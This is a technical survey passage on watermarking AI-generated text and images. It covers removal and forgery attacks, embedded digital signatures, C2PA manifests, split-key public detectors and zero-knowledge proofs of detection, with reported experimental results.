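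The watermark that Gunn and colleagues built from pseudorandom codes survived all ten of their removal attacks at acceptable image quality. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* reports that a single routine edit consistently erased it without visibly damaging the picture. The edit flipped about half of the codeword's bits. If each bit has an even chance of being wrong, the result is a random string, which a detector with a low false positive rate has to reject. This limit doesn't depend on assumptions about judging quality or mixing, but it applies only to edits that change the hidden bits this heavily. In text, changes this extensive would normally alter the content.

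In Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and write that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. In their tests of a version for outside partners, the detector recognised 99.98% of marked images after common edits, such as changes to colour, and 99.7% when those edits were at their harshest. These figures measure robustness to ordinary processing, so they do not conflict with Waterloo's. Google can update its detector in response to a new attack, but it cannot strengthen the marks in images it has already released. Other researchers are trying to build more resistant marks. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), for example, proposes combining two kinds of watermark to defend against the Waterloo tool.

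### Weak robustness and dependence on secrecy

If someone can remove a watermark while knowing nothing about it, the watermark has weak robustness. This doesn't show that the scheme violates Kerckhoffs's principle, because keeping the design secret would not have prevented the removal.

The attacker in the $10 attack on text knew the public method. But MBZUAI reports that an attack trained against one watermark worked about as well against another, so hiding the second design would have made little difference. All four watermarks changed the probabilities of individual words, so the result may not extend to other kinds. Lukas and Aremu advise companies to assume that their algorithm will leak.

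If the Waterloo tool already hides 79% of SynthID images from the detector, publishing the detector could raise that share by at most 21 percentage points. Keeping the detector private can help a little even when the watermark is weak. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the removal rate would have risen from 26% to 36% if the attacker had been able to see the detector's score and stop at the best moment.

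Forgery is a better test of the principle than removal, because the random walk doesn't help a forger. If the walk starts from an unmarked answer, the answer it ends at doesn't depend on the key either, so the detector flags it no more often than its false positive rate allows. To do better, a forger has to learn something about the key or make small changes to genuine marked output, as Pang did with Turing's date of birth.

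## Digital signatures hidden in the content, which anyone can check

Publishing the detector of a secret-key watermark gives forgers the key. Digital signatures, like those on AACS's Media Key Blocks, avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. Since 2023, cryptographers have tried to hide such signatures inside generated text and images.

### What a signature guarantees

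A signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a private key and a matching public key. The second uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. The third uses the public key to check whether a signature matches a message.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. The standard definition assumes the attacker knows the algorithms and the public key, and can obtain valid signatures on any number of other messages. Only the private key is secret. Such a scheme therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, even though anyone can check a signature.

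Signatures are long for something that must fit inside a text or picture. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, compare three standard types at the usual 128-bit security level. An RSA signature needs at least 3,072 bits, an ECDSA signature 512, and a BLS signature on the most widely used curve 384. They do not expect signatures to become much shorter in the foreseeable future.

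### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to the content instead of hiding a signature in it. The record, called a manifest, describes how the content was made, edited and distributed. It also contains a cryptographic hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the content changes. Anyone can check the signature with existing public-key infrastructure. To move a manifest to a different picture, a forger would have to break the signature or find another picture with the same hash, and neither is feasible.

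The manifest is easy to lose, however. Anyone can delete it, and much of the web's infrastructure does not readily support it, so it may also disappear when an honest user shares a file. If a website compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. The C2PA working group has considered reattaching lost manifests using a watermark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. The link between picture and manifest would then be only as secure as that watermark or fingerprint.

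Fairoze and colleagues also show how to put the signature into the picture itself. A digital picture stores each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The provider halves every number, rounds down and signs the resulting list. It then hides the signature in the original numbers, making a number even to store a 0 and odd to store a 1. For example, 146 and 147 both become 73 when halved and rounded down, so the provider can use either without changing the signed list. No number changes by more than 1, which is too little for viewers to see.

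This hidden signature is as hard to forge as any other digital signature, and websites can't remove it by stripping metadata. But ordinary JPEG compression changes many of the numbers by more than 1, which destroys the signature.

### A signature in the choice of words

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide a digital signature in generated text. The method first appeared in 2023 and was the first publicly detectable watermark for language models, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024). It is meant for people who cannot rely on the provider's detector. For example, a patient may not want to upload a medical summary to find out whether an AI wrote it, and a court should not have to ask an accused company whether its model produced the evidence.

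The system divides the text into short blocks and works as follows:

1. The model writes an opening block in the usual way.
2. The provider hashes this block and signs the hash with its private key.
3. An error-correcting code adds some redundancy to the signature. The provider then combines the result with a second hash of the opening block, which makes the bits look random.
4. The model writes another block, and the provider hashes it to a single bit. If this matches the first bit of the disguised signature, the block stays. Otherwise, the provider discards it and the model tries again.
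5. The provider repeats the fourth step for each remaining bit.

Suppose the opening block is "The storm hit us" and the first bit to hide is 1. The model continues with "early on Sunday", which hashes to 0, so the provider discards it. The next attempt, "before midnight", hashes to 1, so the provider keeps it. Each bit takes two attempts on average.

To check a text, anyone can hash the opening block, read one bit from each block after it, undo the disguise, correct any errors and verify the signature with the public key. They need neither the model nor the prompt. If they do not know where the signed passage begins, they can try every starting point.

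The selection hardly changes the model's writing, provided that each block leaves enough choice. Fairoze and colleagues assume that no possible block has a probability above 2^(−α), where α measures the available choice in bits. The hash then divides the possible blocks into two groups of nearly equal total probability. Except with a probability of at most 2 · 2^(−α), each group's share differs from one half by less than

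½ · √α · 2^(−α/2).

Since the signature bits look random, choosing blocks to match them leaves the overall distribution almost unchanged. With 10 bits of choice the difference is below 5 percentage points, and with 20 bits it is below 0.22 percentage points. This holds only for readers without the public key, because anyone who has it can recognise the mark.

In a test with the open model Mistral 7B, GPT-4 Turbo rated marked and unmarked texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score for every method, including ordinary generation, was between 27 and 40, with no significant differences. The scores varied so widely that this test would probably have missed a small loss of quality.

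The scheme needs the error-correcting code for predictable passages. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", which may hash to the wrong bit. If a set number of attempts fail, the provider accepts the best available block and leaves an error for the code to correct. Allowing for two such errors increased the hidden data from 328 bits to 360.

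### How much text must survive

If ℓ is the length of a block and s is the number of signature bits, one complete signed passage has a length of ℓ(1 + s). This consists of the opening block and one block for each bit. In a long text made of such passages, a copied excerpt may begin in the middle of one, so it must be about twice as long to be sure of containing a whole passage. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the length that guarantees detection as

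2ℓ(1 + s).

Fairoze and colleagues used blocks of 16 or 32 characters. They counted characters rather than tokens because splitting the same text into tokens twice can give different results. The table below applies the formula to their values and converts characters to words at six characters per word, including the space.

| Block length in characters | Signature bits | One signed passage | Unbroken text that guarantees detection |
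|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 328 | 5,264 characters | 10,528 characters, or about 1,750 words |
| 16 | 360 | 5,776 characters | 11,552 characters, or about 1,930 words |
| 32 | 328 | 10,528 characters | 21,056 characters, or about 3,510 words |
| 32 | 360 | 11,552 characters | 23,104 characters, or about 3,850 words |

Hiding two bits in each block roughly halves these lengths. It takes four attempts per block instead of two, but only half as many blocks, so the total work stays the same. Four bits per block would double the total work, and eight would increase it sixteenfold.

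Even about 900 words of unbroken text is longer than many chatbot answers. In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues prevented the model from stopping until it had hidden the whole signature. Changing one word in each paragraph would leave no unbroken stretch long enough. The researchers accept that their mark is easy to remove and recommend it only for long texts where robustness does not matter.

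The protection against forgery is also limited, because the signature covers only the opening block. The proof guarantees that any text the detector accepts shares a run of ℓ characters with a genuine one, but not that the provider's model wrote the rest. A run of 16 characters is shorter than the phrase "on the other hand". The method can require a longer shared run, but the passages would then have to be longer too.

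### Why signatures and edits conflict

A watermark must survive ordinary changes to the text, but a signature must fail if anyone changes the signed message. The error-correcting code can repair a few damaged bits of the signature, but it cannot restore the signed opening block, because the detector has no other copy. If one letter of that block changes, the signature no longer matches.

Changes to the later blocks also do more damage than the code can usually repair. In the full algorithm, each block's hash covers that block and all earlier blocks in the same passage, so one changed word makes about half of the bits read after it wrong. The code in the experiments could correct only two errors.

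A provider could avoid some of these failures by signing a description of the content that stays the same when the wording or pixels change slightly. The description must also be hard to match with different content, or a forger could reuse the signature.

### Signing a description of an image

In the February 2025 paper on images, Fairoze and colleagues combine a signature with two machine-learning tools. One is an ordinary image watermark that hides a string of bits and reads it back. The other is a robust embedding, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures should have similar lists, and it should be infeasible to find a picture that looks different from a given one but has a similar list.

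They want a mark that nobody can forge without the private key, even if they have everything else, and that survives the ordinary changes pictures go through when people share them. They do not require it to survive deliberate removal. The detector must contain no secrets, and the marked picture must look like the original.

To mark a picture, the provider computes its embedding, signs the embedding, and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture. The detector reads them back and checks the signature with the public key. It also computes a new embedding from the picture and compares it with the signed one. The two should still be close if somebody has compressed the picture, but far apart if somebody has moved the hidden data to a different picture.

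Fairoze and colleagues prove that this construction works if all three components do and the hidden data fit. It survives any change that both the watermark and the embedding survive. Its failure rate is at most the sum of their failure rates, plus a negligible amount. For example, if the watermark fails on 1% of compressed pictures and the embedding on 2%, the construction fails on at most about 3%.

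The researchers then tested whether existing embedding models are secure enough. They measured how often a model gave a higher similarity score to a photograph and a heavily altered copy of it than to two unrelated photographs. Guessing would be right half the time. The best versions of two models, DINOv2 and SSCD, were right 99.0% and 98.6% of the time.

The models did much worse when an attacker who had the embedding model could alter the pictures. With changes of at most 4 on the 255-point colour scale, the best version of SSCD was right only 5.7% of the time, so it almost always rated the unrelated picture as more similar. DINOv2 resisted noticeably better, but the researchers used only a basic attack and expected one designed for a particular model to reduce accuracy further. They concluded that an attacker could efficiently break every model they tested.

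This attack matters because a public detector must include the embedding model. A forger who can give a different picture nearly the same embedding can reuse a genuine signature without the private key. A similar weakness appeared in 2021, when Apple put an embedding model called NeuralHash on users' devices to detect images of child sexual abuse. People soon developed attacks that made different images match.

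Capacity is another obstacle. The image watermark TrustMark could hold at most about 200 bits before errors became significant, while the BLS signature alone needs 384. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacity to improve and suggest storing the data in an online database, with only a reference to it in the image. They consider the insecure embeddings the main reason nobody could deploy their scheme. Better models tended to resist attacks slightly better, which gave the researchers some hope, but the trend was weak and the scheme needs the chance of forgery to be negligible.

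### What a detector ought to accept

A detector that tolerates edits needs a definition of which edited texts still count as the provider's. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) bases this definition on an imagined ledger of every prompt and response. A fixed rule uses the ledger to decide whether a text belongs to the provider, for example by accepting any text that differs from a recorded response in at most 5% of its positions. A good watermark gives the same answers as this ideal attribution rule without the ledger, which would hold users' private conversations and need constant updating.

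A false positive is then a text that the detector accepts but the rule rejects. Unlike ordinary soundness, this definition protects people who have read or used the model's output. Ordinary soundness assumes that the writer has had no exposure to marked text, which is true of fewer and fewer people.

The rule must also exclude text that the model copied. Otherwise, a user could ask it to repeat a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page would enter the ledger although the provider has no claim to it. Song and Shahabi require that no text chosen in advance can become attributable this way. In their construction for language models, the provider signs a block only if the model had enough choice in writing it.

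The construction is a variant of one that Christ and Gunn proposed in 2024. The provider signs each block of a response and uses a pseudorandom code to hide the signature in the next block. It publishes the key for checking signatures and both keys of the code, and keeps only the signing key secret. Anyone can therefore produce a codeword, but the detector rejects any that does not contain a valid signature.

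Song and Shahabi prove that even an attacker with all the published keys cannot get a pair of blocks accepted unless the first is an exact copy of a genuine block. The code tolerates changes to the second block but not the first. Their robustness proof covers only attackers who can query the detector but do not have its key, and they leave open whether robustness is possible once the detector is public. The code by Christ, Golowich and colleagues stays robust when the detection key is public, so it might help with the second block, but it would not protect the first.

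### Robust signatures

Song and Shahabi suspected that a signature could tolerate small changes to the message, and two months later they built one with a third cryptographer, Lin. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a robust signature as one that remains valid for a message if and only if the message is close to the one the provider signed.

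Their main tool is a property-preserving hash, which other cryptographers introduced in 2019. An ordinary hash shows only whether two messages are identical, but a property-preserving hash lets anyone tell from two short hashes whether the original messages were close. The answer is reliable even if an attacker who knows the hash function chose the messages. Existing image embeddings lack this guarantee.

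To sign a block y, the provider computes its hash h(y) and an ordinary signature on that hash. Together, the hash and the ordinary signature form the robust signature. To check an altered block, the detector verifies the ordinary signature on h(y), hashes the altered block, and compares the two hashes to test whether the blocks are close. If blocks have 1,000 bits and the permitted difference is 5%, the signature remains valid after 40 bits change but not after 60.

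A forger who wants to attach a signature to a very different block must either make a new signature, which would require breaking the ordinary signature scheme, or reuse an old one, which would require the hash to misclassify two distant blocks as close. Lin and colleagues prove that both are infeasible if the ordinary signature is secure and no one can feasibly find two messages with the same value under a standard hash function.

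As in the earlier construction, each block of the response carries the signature of the block before it. The detector can require a longer chain of blocks to match. The proof then shows that all but the last come from consecutive blocks of a single response, so a forger cannot assemble the chain from several responses. The last block lacks this protection because no later block carries its signature.

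The detector can also recover most of the original text from an altered copy. This helps with forgeries like Pang's false birth date for Alan Turing. The detector would still accept the altered text, but anyone with the public key could recover the signed block and see the year the model wrote.

The amount of editing that the watermark tolerates depends heavily on whether the detector is public.

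| Construction | Changes allowed in the signed block | Changes allowed in the text carrying the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark by Fairoze and colleagues | None | At most two wrong bits in the experiments |
| Signature in a pseudorandom code, by Song and Shahabi | None | A fixed share, against attackers without the detection key |
| Robust signature with a secret detector, by Lin and colleagues | A fixed share | A fixed share |
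| Robust signature with a public detector, by Lin and colleagues | A share that shrinks as blocks grow | A share that shrinks as blocks grow |

The secret version uses a pseudorandom code and depends on a strong form of the LPN assumption. The public version hides its signatures with the method of Fairoze and colleagues, which tolerates fewer errors. The public version's proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random and assumes that the model always has enough choice. Lin and colleagues show that a public text watermark can be both unforgeable and somewhat robust, though less robust than the secret version.

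It is also less robust to ordinary editing than the word "close" suggests, because the proof covers only substitutions. Adding a word near the start of a block shifts everything after it, so a comparison by position finds many differences even though the wording is almost the same. The detector can still succeed if another part of the text contains an intact chain. Lin and colleagues believe that signatures which tolerate insertions and deletions are achievable, but had not built one.

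Robust signatures also need more space than ordinary ones. An ordinary signature has a fixed length, while the property-preserving hash takes up a roughly constant fraction of the block it describes. The text watermark already needed thousands of characters to carry a few hundred bits. The 2026 paper is theoretical and does not report how much text a working version would need.

Lin and colleagues argue that their approach could also overcome the obstacle for images by replacing the insecure embedding with a property-preserving hash. Existing hashes of this kind compare pictures securely, but their measures of closeness do not yet match what people see as similar. They can count differing bits or, under a newly proposed assumption, add up differences between pixel values. Cropping a picture slightly would move every pixel, so the cropped picture would be very different from the original by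 either measure. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the pixel-value version may also be impractical.

### Separate networks for embedding and detection

Liu and colleagues tried to separate embedding from detection without a digital signature. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the method trains one neural network to embed a signal in text and another to detect it. The embedding network acts as the private key and the detection network as the public key, so the provider could release the detection network while keeping the embedding network private.

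This method does not need to fit hundreds of exact signature bits in the text, so it could in principle work on shorter texts and survive more editing. But the only evidence of its security is experimental, and there is no proof that someone who has the detection network can't use it to produce text the network will accept. In their work on images, Fairoze and colleagues expect any public detector that relies on deep learning to face attacks like those that broke the embedding models.

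## Publishing half of the key, or proving a detection without the key

A digital signature hidden in text needs long unaltered passages, so researchers have also looked for ways to let outsiders check the secret-key watermarks that companies already use. A provider can publish half of its key and use the other half to catch tampering with the public half. Or it can keep the whole key secret and prove to outsiders that it ran the detector correctly.

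### What a public detector costs the provider

Milis and colleagues at Meta argue that a public detector would be useful even if determined attackers could evade it. Someone who receives an email could check whether an AI agent wrote it, and a social network could run several companies' detectors without an agreement with each company. Providers keep their detectors private because they assume that publishing them would also help attackers, but nobody had measured how much it would help them until Milis and colleagues' study in October 2026.

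The researchers used the open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer 1,000 questions from Reddit. They tested the Gumbel method and a green list, each with one key and with two, which gave four watermarks. The two-key versions picked one of the keys at random for each token. The false positive rate was one in a thousand. Removal attacks started from a marked answer, and forgery attacks started from an answer written by a person.

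The attacker either had a smaller language model rephrase the whole text or replaced up to 10% of the words. The table shows the range of success rates across the four watermarks.

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no answers | Score of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by replacing words | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
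| Forgery by replacing words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

An attacker who is willing to rephrase the whole text hardly needs a detector. A detector's token-level scores raised an already high success rate by 5 to 30 percentage points. With a different rephrasing model, Gemma-3-4B, 99% of texts marked with the two-key Gumbel method lost their mark without any detector, though the wording changed more. The scores helped much more with light editing. Replacing a tenth of the words defeated the one-key Gumbel watermark 1.5% of the time without a detector and 72% of the time with token-level scores.

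Forgery depends far more on the detector. Forgery almost never worked without a detector, but one that gave token-level scores raised the success rate to 79% against the one-key green list. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because such a detector contains the key.

Someone removing a mark can use yes/no answers to decide when to stop, so rephrasing with them succeeded more often and changed the text slightly less. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, but this attack needs only a few per text, so the limit would have to be very strict. The answers help a forger much less, because they don't show which words to change. A limit is still necessary, because about one in a thousand unmarked texts passes by accident, so a forger could keep submitting texts until one passed.

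Some detectors return a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. Researchers found that p-values leak almost as much information as token-level scores. An attacker can compare the p-values for slightly different versions of a text to estimate what each word contributes. This takes at least twice as many queries as reading token-level scores directly.

### Two keys and a test for imbalance

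Milis and colleagues propose publishing one of the two keys in Meta's TextSeal, which uses the Gumbel method. Each key is used to choose about half of the tokens, so a detector can find the mark with either key alone. Anyone could run a detector with the public key, while the provider keeps one that uses both.

The public detector is weaker because it uses only half of the signal. It recognised 91% of complete, unedited answers, compared with 98% for the full detector. From only the first 100 tokens, it recognised 25%, compared with 58% for the full detector.

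An attacker who studies the public detector changes the evidence for the public key but has no guidance about the private one. The provider can look for the resulting imbalance. It computes the total score under each key and takes the difference:

T = S_pub − S_priv.

If nobody has tampered with the text, the two keys are interchangeable, so each token's contribution to T is as likely to be positive as negative. Using the public detector to forge a watermark makes T unusually high, and using it to remove one makes T unusually low.

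To decide what counts as unusual, the provider randomly flips the signs of the contributions and recalculates the total, repeating this 50,000 times. The p-value for forgery is

(1 + number of recalculated totals that are at least T) / (1 + 50,000).

Suppose a text has ten tokens and all of them score higher under the public key. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs gives a total as high as T, so the chance of such an imbalance in an untampered text is just under one in a thousand. That is low enough to flag the text at the researchers' threshold.

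The provider first runs the full detector. If the detector finds a mark, the provider tests for forgery. Otherwise, it tests for removal. An unmarked text can cause a false alarm in either step, so its overall false alarm rate is about two in a thousand. The forgery test wrongly flagged 0.17% of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forged.

The next table shows how often attackers with token-level scores succeeded against this system. An attack on the public detector succeeds if that detector gives the wrong answer. An attack on the provider must get past both the full detector and the imbalance test.

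| Attack | Succeeds against the public detector | Succeeds against the provider | Succeeds against the provider without using a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, rephrasing | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Removal, 5% of words replaced | 92% | 18% | 3% |
| Removal, 10% of words replaced | 99.8% | 32% | 7% |
| Removal, 20% of words replaced | 99.9% | 3% | 27% |
| Forgery, 10% of words replaced | 56% | 18% | near 0% |
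| Forgery, 20% of words replaced | 99% | 19% | near 0% |
| Forgery, 40% of words replaced | 99.9% | 0% | near 0% |

The public detector helps an attacker remove the watermark only if they change few words. An attacker who edits more heavily is better off ignoring it, because using it creates an imbalance that the provider can see. The detector does help forgers, but the more they raise the public score, the more likely the provider is to catch them.

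The results were similar in 17 languages. Forgeries that replaced 20% of the words got past the provider 18% of the time on average, with rates from 4% in Hindi to 36% in Pashto. Each language had fewer than 100 texts. The method also works with green lists and SynthID-Text if the provider uses two keys.

### Attackers who expect the imbalance test

Those attackers didn't know about the imbalance test, but Milis and colleagues also tried attackers who did and who used the public scores to avoid triggering it. Against the provider, the best of these forgers succeeded 45% of the time when they could replace up to 20% of the words, more than double the rate for forgers who ignored the test. Attempts to remove the watermark by rephrasing succeeded 99% of the time, compared with about 81% without a detector. When attackers had only yes/no answers, those who tried to remove the watermark by replacing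 words did no better than they would have without a detector, given the same limit on changes.

The paper describes the provider's liability as "real but bounded". A 45% success rate is a high bound if the forged text is defamatory, because the forger can try several versions. That rate also applies only if somebody asks the provider to check the text. Nearly all of these careful forgeries passed the public detector, so a journalist who relied on it alone would accept them. The public cannot run the imbalance test because it requires the private key.

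The test also misses forgeries that do not depend on the public detector. If a forger changes a date in a genuine answer, the edit weakens both halves of the watermark about equally. A forger who learns the watermark from a large collection of output learns both halves, although this attack rarely worked when the context was three tokens long.

The researchers tried giving the public key a longer context to make the imbalance test more sensitive to ordinary rephrasing. Edits then damaged the public half faster, which created an imbalance. But the longer context weakened the full detector more than it helped the test, so they kept the contexts equal.

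### Public detectors in the 1990s

Hartung and Girod (1997), in *Fast public-key watermarking of compressed video*, had already proposed a spread-spectrum watermark that the public could read. *Tamper-Proof Image Watermarking, Based on Existing Public Key Infrastructure* describes this as a "partly known key". The recipient gets part of the key and can check or remove only the corresponding part of the watermark. The rest stays in the video.

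Both schemes are secure only while the unpublished part of the key stays secret. The two halves of a split key are unrelated secrets, unlike the two keys of a digital signature, so checking one half reveals nothing about the other. The private half is an ordinary secret-key watermark with half the signal, and it can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle like any other. The public half cannot show who wrote a text, because anyone who has its key can imitate it. A split-key watermark is therefore not publicly detectable in the strict sense.

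Other researchers of the period designed asymmetric watermarks, which have different keys for embedding and detection. They hoped to use these watermarks in copy protection, where a recorder in a customer's home would check for a watermark and refuse to copy marked films. In Furon and Duhamel's method, for example, the embedding key is a noise pattern and a filter. The detection key describes only how strongly the filter passes each frequency, which is not enough to reconstruct the filter or the noise.

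In *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, Miller found that, for the designs Miller examined, knowing such a detector allows attacks that would otherwise be impossible. An attacker with the detection key could find the smallest change to a marked picture that would make the detector reject it, without learning the embedding key. In one design, the changed picture could be closer to the original than the marked copy was.

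Separate keys therefore do not prevent removal. Miller concluded that designers should first look for a detector that reveals nothing useful for removal, and only then decide whether the embedder needs a secret. The embedder might not need one, because a watermark that nobody could reverse even with every key is conceivable, though Miller knew of none.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, added that a public detection key makes query attacks worse. The attacker can run the detector on their own computer as often as they like, so the provider can't limit or notice the queries.

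### Proving something without revealing it

If a provider with a split key says in a dispute that a text is a forgery, it relies on a private score that nobody else can check. It could show its private key to a court, but anyone who saw the key could then forge both halves. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice because it convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

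Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend must then say whether the balls were swapped. A friend who sees the difference always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after enough rounds the colour-blind person is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

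Adelsbach, Rohe and Sadeghi (2005), in *Non-interactive Watermark Detection for a Correlation-Based Watermarking Scheme*, give the three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have:

- Completeness: an honest proof of a true statement always succeeds.
- Soundness: a cheat has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: the person checking the proof learns only that the statement is true.

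The prover usually begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can see the value inside, and the prover cannot change it later. Adelsbach and Sadeghi commit to a number m by publishing

C = g^m · h^r mod n,

where g, h and n are public and r is a random number that hides m. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. Raising a commitment to the power 5 gives a commitment to five times its number. Other people can therefore calculate with the hidden numbers without seeing them.

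This is enough to check a simple watermark. Suppose the secret watermark is (2, 1, 3) and the corresponding values in a picture are (5, 4, 1). The detector's score is

2 · 5 + 1 · 4 + 3 · 1 = 17.

The owner publishes commitments C₁, C₂ and C₃ to the three watermark numbers. The verifier knows the picture, so it can compute C₁⁵ · C₂⁴ · C₃. This product is a commitment to 17, but the verifier can't see the 17.

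If the threshold is 10, the owner must now prove that the hidden score minus 10 is not negative. A whole number is a sum of four squares exactly when it is zero or more. The difference here is 7, or 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². The owner commits to the four numbers and proves in zero knowledge that their squares add up to the hidden difference. The verifier learns that the score reaches the threshold but doesn't learn the score itself. The real protocol also adjusts the score for the overall strength of the picture's values.

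### Early zero-knowledge detectors

Craver's *Zero Knowledge Watermark Detection* (2000) addresses the problem that an owner who reveals a watermark to prove ownership helps the next thief remove it. In the paper's most secure protocol, the owner hides the genuine watermark in a long list of fake ones. The verifier finds all of them in the picture, and the owner proves that at least one is genuine without revealing which.

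Adelsbach and Sadeghi objected that this is safe only if the list is too long for anyone to remove every watermark on it without ruining the picture. The list also reveals something about the genuine mark. They criticised another early protocol because the verifier could estimate the detector's score, which helps with query attacks. Their own protocol reveals only whether the score passes the threshold. With a small change, it also lets an owner prove that a picture does not contain the watermark.

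Adelsbach, Rohe and Sadeghi built a working version in 2005. The owner prepares the whole proof in advance, so the verifier can check it without exchanging messages with the owner. By their figures, the individual proofs for a watermark with 1,000 components would take up about 1.1 megabytes.

### PVMark

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to text watermarks, including green lists and SynthID-Text. It is meant for disputes in which a model's owner accuses somebody of using the model without permission. A court might not trust a detector that only the owner can run, but the owner cannot safely hand over the key.

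For a green-list watermark, PVMark works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its key.
2. When somebody questions a text, the provider runs the detector and counts the green tokens.
3. The provider publishes the count and a proof that this is the correct count for that text under the committed key.
4. Anyone can check the proof and calculate the watermark score from the count.

In the green-list example, the published count would be 90 green tokens out of 200.

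To build the proof, the provider turns the detector into a long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. A token is green if a hash of the secret key, the previous token and the current token falls in the lowest quarter of its range. Each token has a flag f, which is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is not. The equation f · (1 − f) = 0 ensures that f is 0 or 1, and other equations force f to agree with the hash. A final equation adds up the flags.

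Common hash functions such as SHA-256 rearrange individual bits, which takes many equations to express in a zero-knowledge proof. Duan and colleagues therefore use hash functions designed for these proofs, such as Poseidon. The embedder must use the same hash function as the proof, so a provider that uses a different one would have to change how it watermarks new text.

Preparing the proof for 2,000 tokens on a server took about 30 seconds for green lists and 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, because SynthID-Text gives each token 30 scores instead of one. Checking the proof took at most two seconds. Proofs for a 200-token text with a green list ranged from 0.8 to 14 kilobytes, depending on the proof system. The system that was fastest for long texts produced proofs of about 10 kilobytes. These times and sizes are reasonable for a court case but high for a service that checks millions of texts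 a day.

For the proof to be convincing, the provider must commit to its key before the disputed text appears. Otherwise, a provider that wanted to disown a harmful text could run the detector with the wrong key and produce a valid proof that the detector found nothing. A provider that wanted to claim somebody else's text could try different keys until one matched, which would take about a thousand attempts at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

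The proof doesn't show that the provider's model marks its output with the committed key. An auditor could test this by generating new text with the model and asking for a proof of the detection result.

Duan and colleagues state that PVMark is "not a publicly detectable scheme". Outsiders can check a detection but cannot perform one, so the provider can no longer lie about the result but can still refuse to test a text. PVMark therefore only partly answers Fernandez's objection that a provider who runs its own detector is both judge and jury.

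### A public registry of signed identifiers

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DHMARK*, propose a watermark that outsiders could check without the provider's help. The provider embeds only a 32-bit identifier in the text and stores its signature on that identifier in a public registry.

A verifier can match a text to its identifier even if part of the identifier is damaged. The system turns the identifier into 96 equations, each of which adds three of the identifier's bits. The answer is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even, so the bits 1, 1 and 1 give 1. Every possible next token counts as a vote on one of the equations, and the model is more likely to choose tokens that vote for the right answer. The verifier takes the majority vote on each equation. If five tokens vote 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, it takes the answer to be 1 despite the wrong vote. It then compares the results with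 the identifiers in the registry.

Fu and colleagues tested this with an open Llama model, 30 prompts and answers of 2,000 tokens. The detector found the watermark in all 30 unedited texts, and in 29 or 30 after each of eight kinds of edit, such as deleting 10% of the tokens at random. With 500-token answers, random deletion reduced detection to 80%. They did not test paraphrasing, which removed watermarks most effectively in the Meta study.

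The detector accepted none of the 90 texts that it should have rejected, but 90 is too few to show a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 3%, the detector would still accept none of 90 independent texts about 6% of the time. The result is also hard to reconcile with the test the paper describes. Unmarked text should agree with about half of the equations by chance, and the detector required agreement on only half, although the security proof requires a threshold above one half. The detector should therefore have accepted many unmarked texts, but it accepted none, even when the researchers lowered the threshold to 30%.

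The cryptography is also incomplete. The design needs a function that lets only the provider assign votes but lets anyone check them, and the prototype has a placeholder for it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can work out how each token votes, a forger could write new text that supports an identifier already in the registry. The signature would prove that the provider had approved the identifier, but not that the provider's model wrote the text.

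The verifier also needs to know the context in which the provider signed the identifier, including the prompt. Someone who finds a text online often will not know this context.

### What outsiders learn from each method

| Method | What the provider publishes | What it keeps secret | Can outsiders test a text themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split key, by Milis and colleagues | One of two keys, or answers from a detector that uses it | The other key | Yes, but only for the public half |
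| Zero-knowledge detection, by Adelsbach and Sadeghi | Commitments, and a proof that the score passes the threshold | The watermark and the exact score | No |
| PVMark, by Duan and colleagues | A commitment to the key, and the green-token count with a proof | The key | No |
| DHMark, by Fu and colleagues | Signed identifiers and a way to read each token's vote | The signing key and, in the intended design, the key that assigns votes | Yes |

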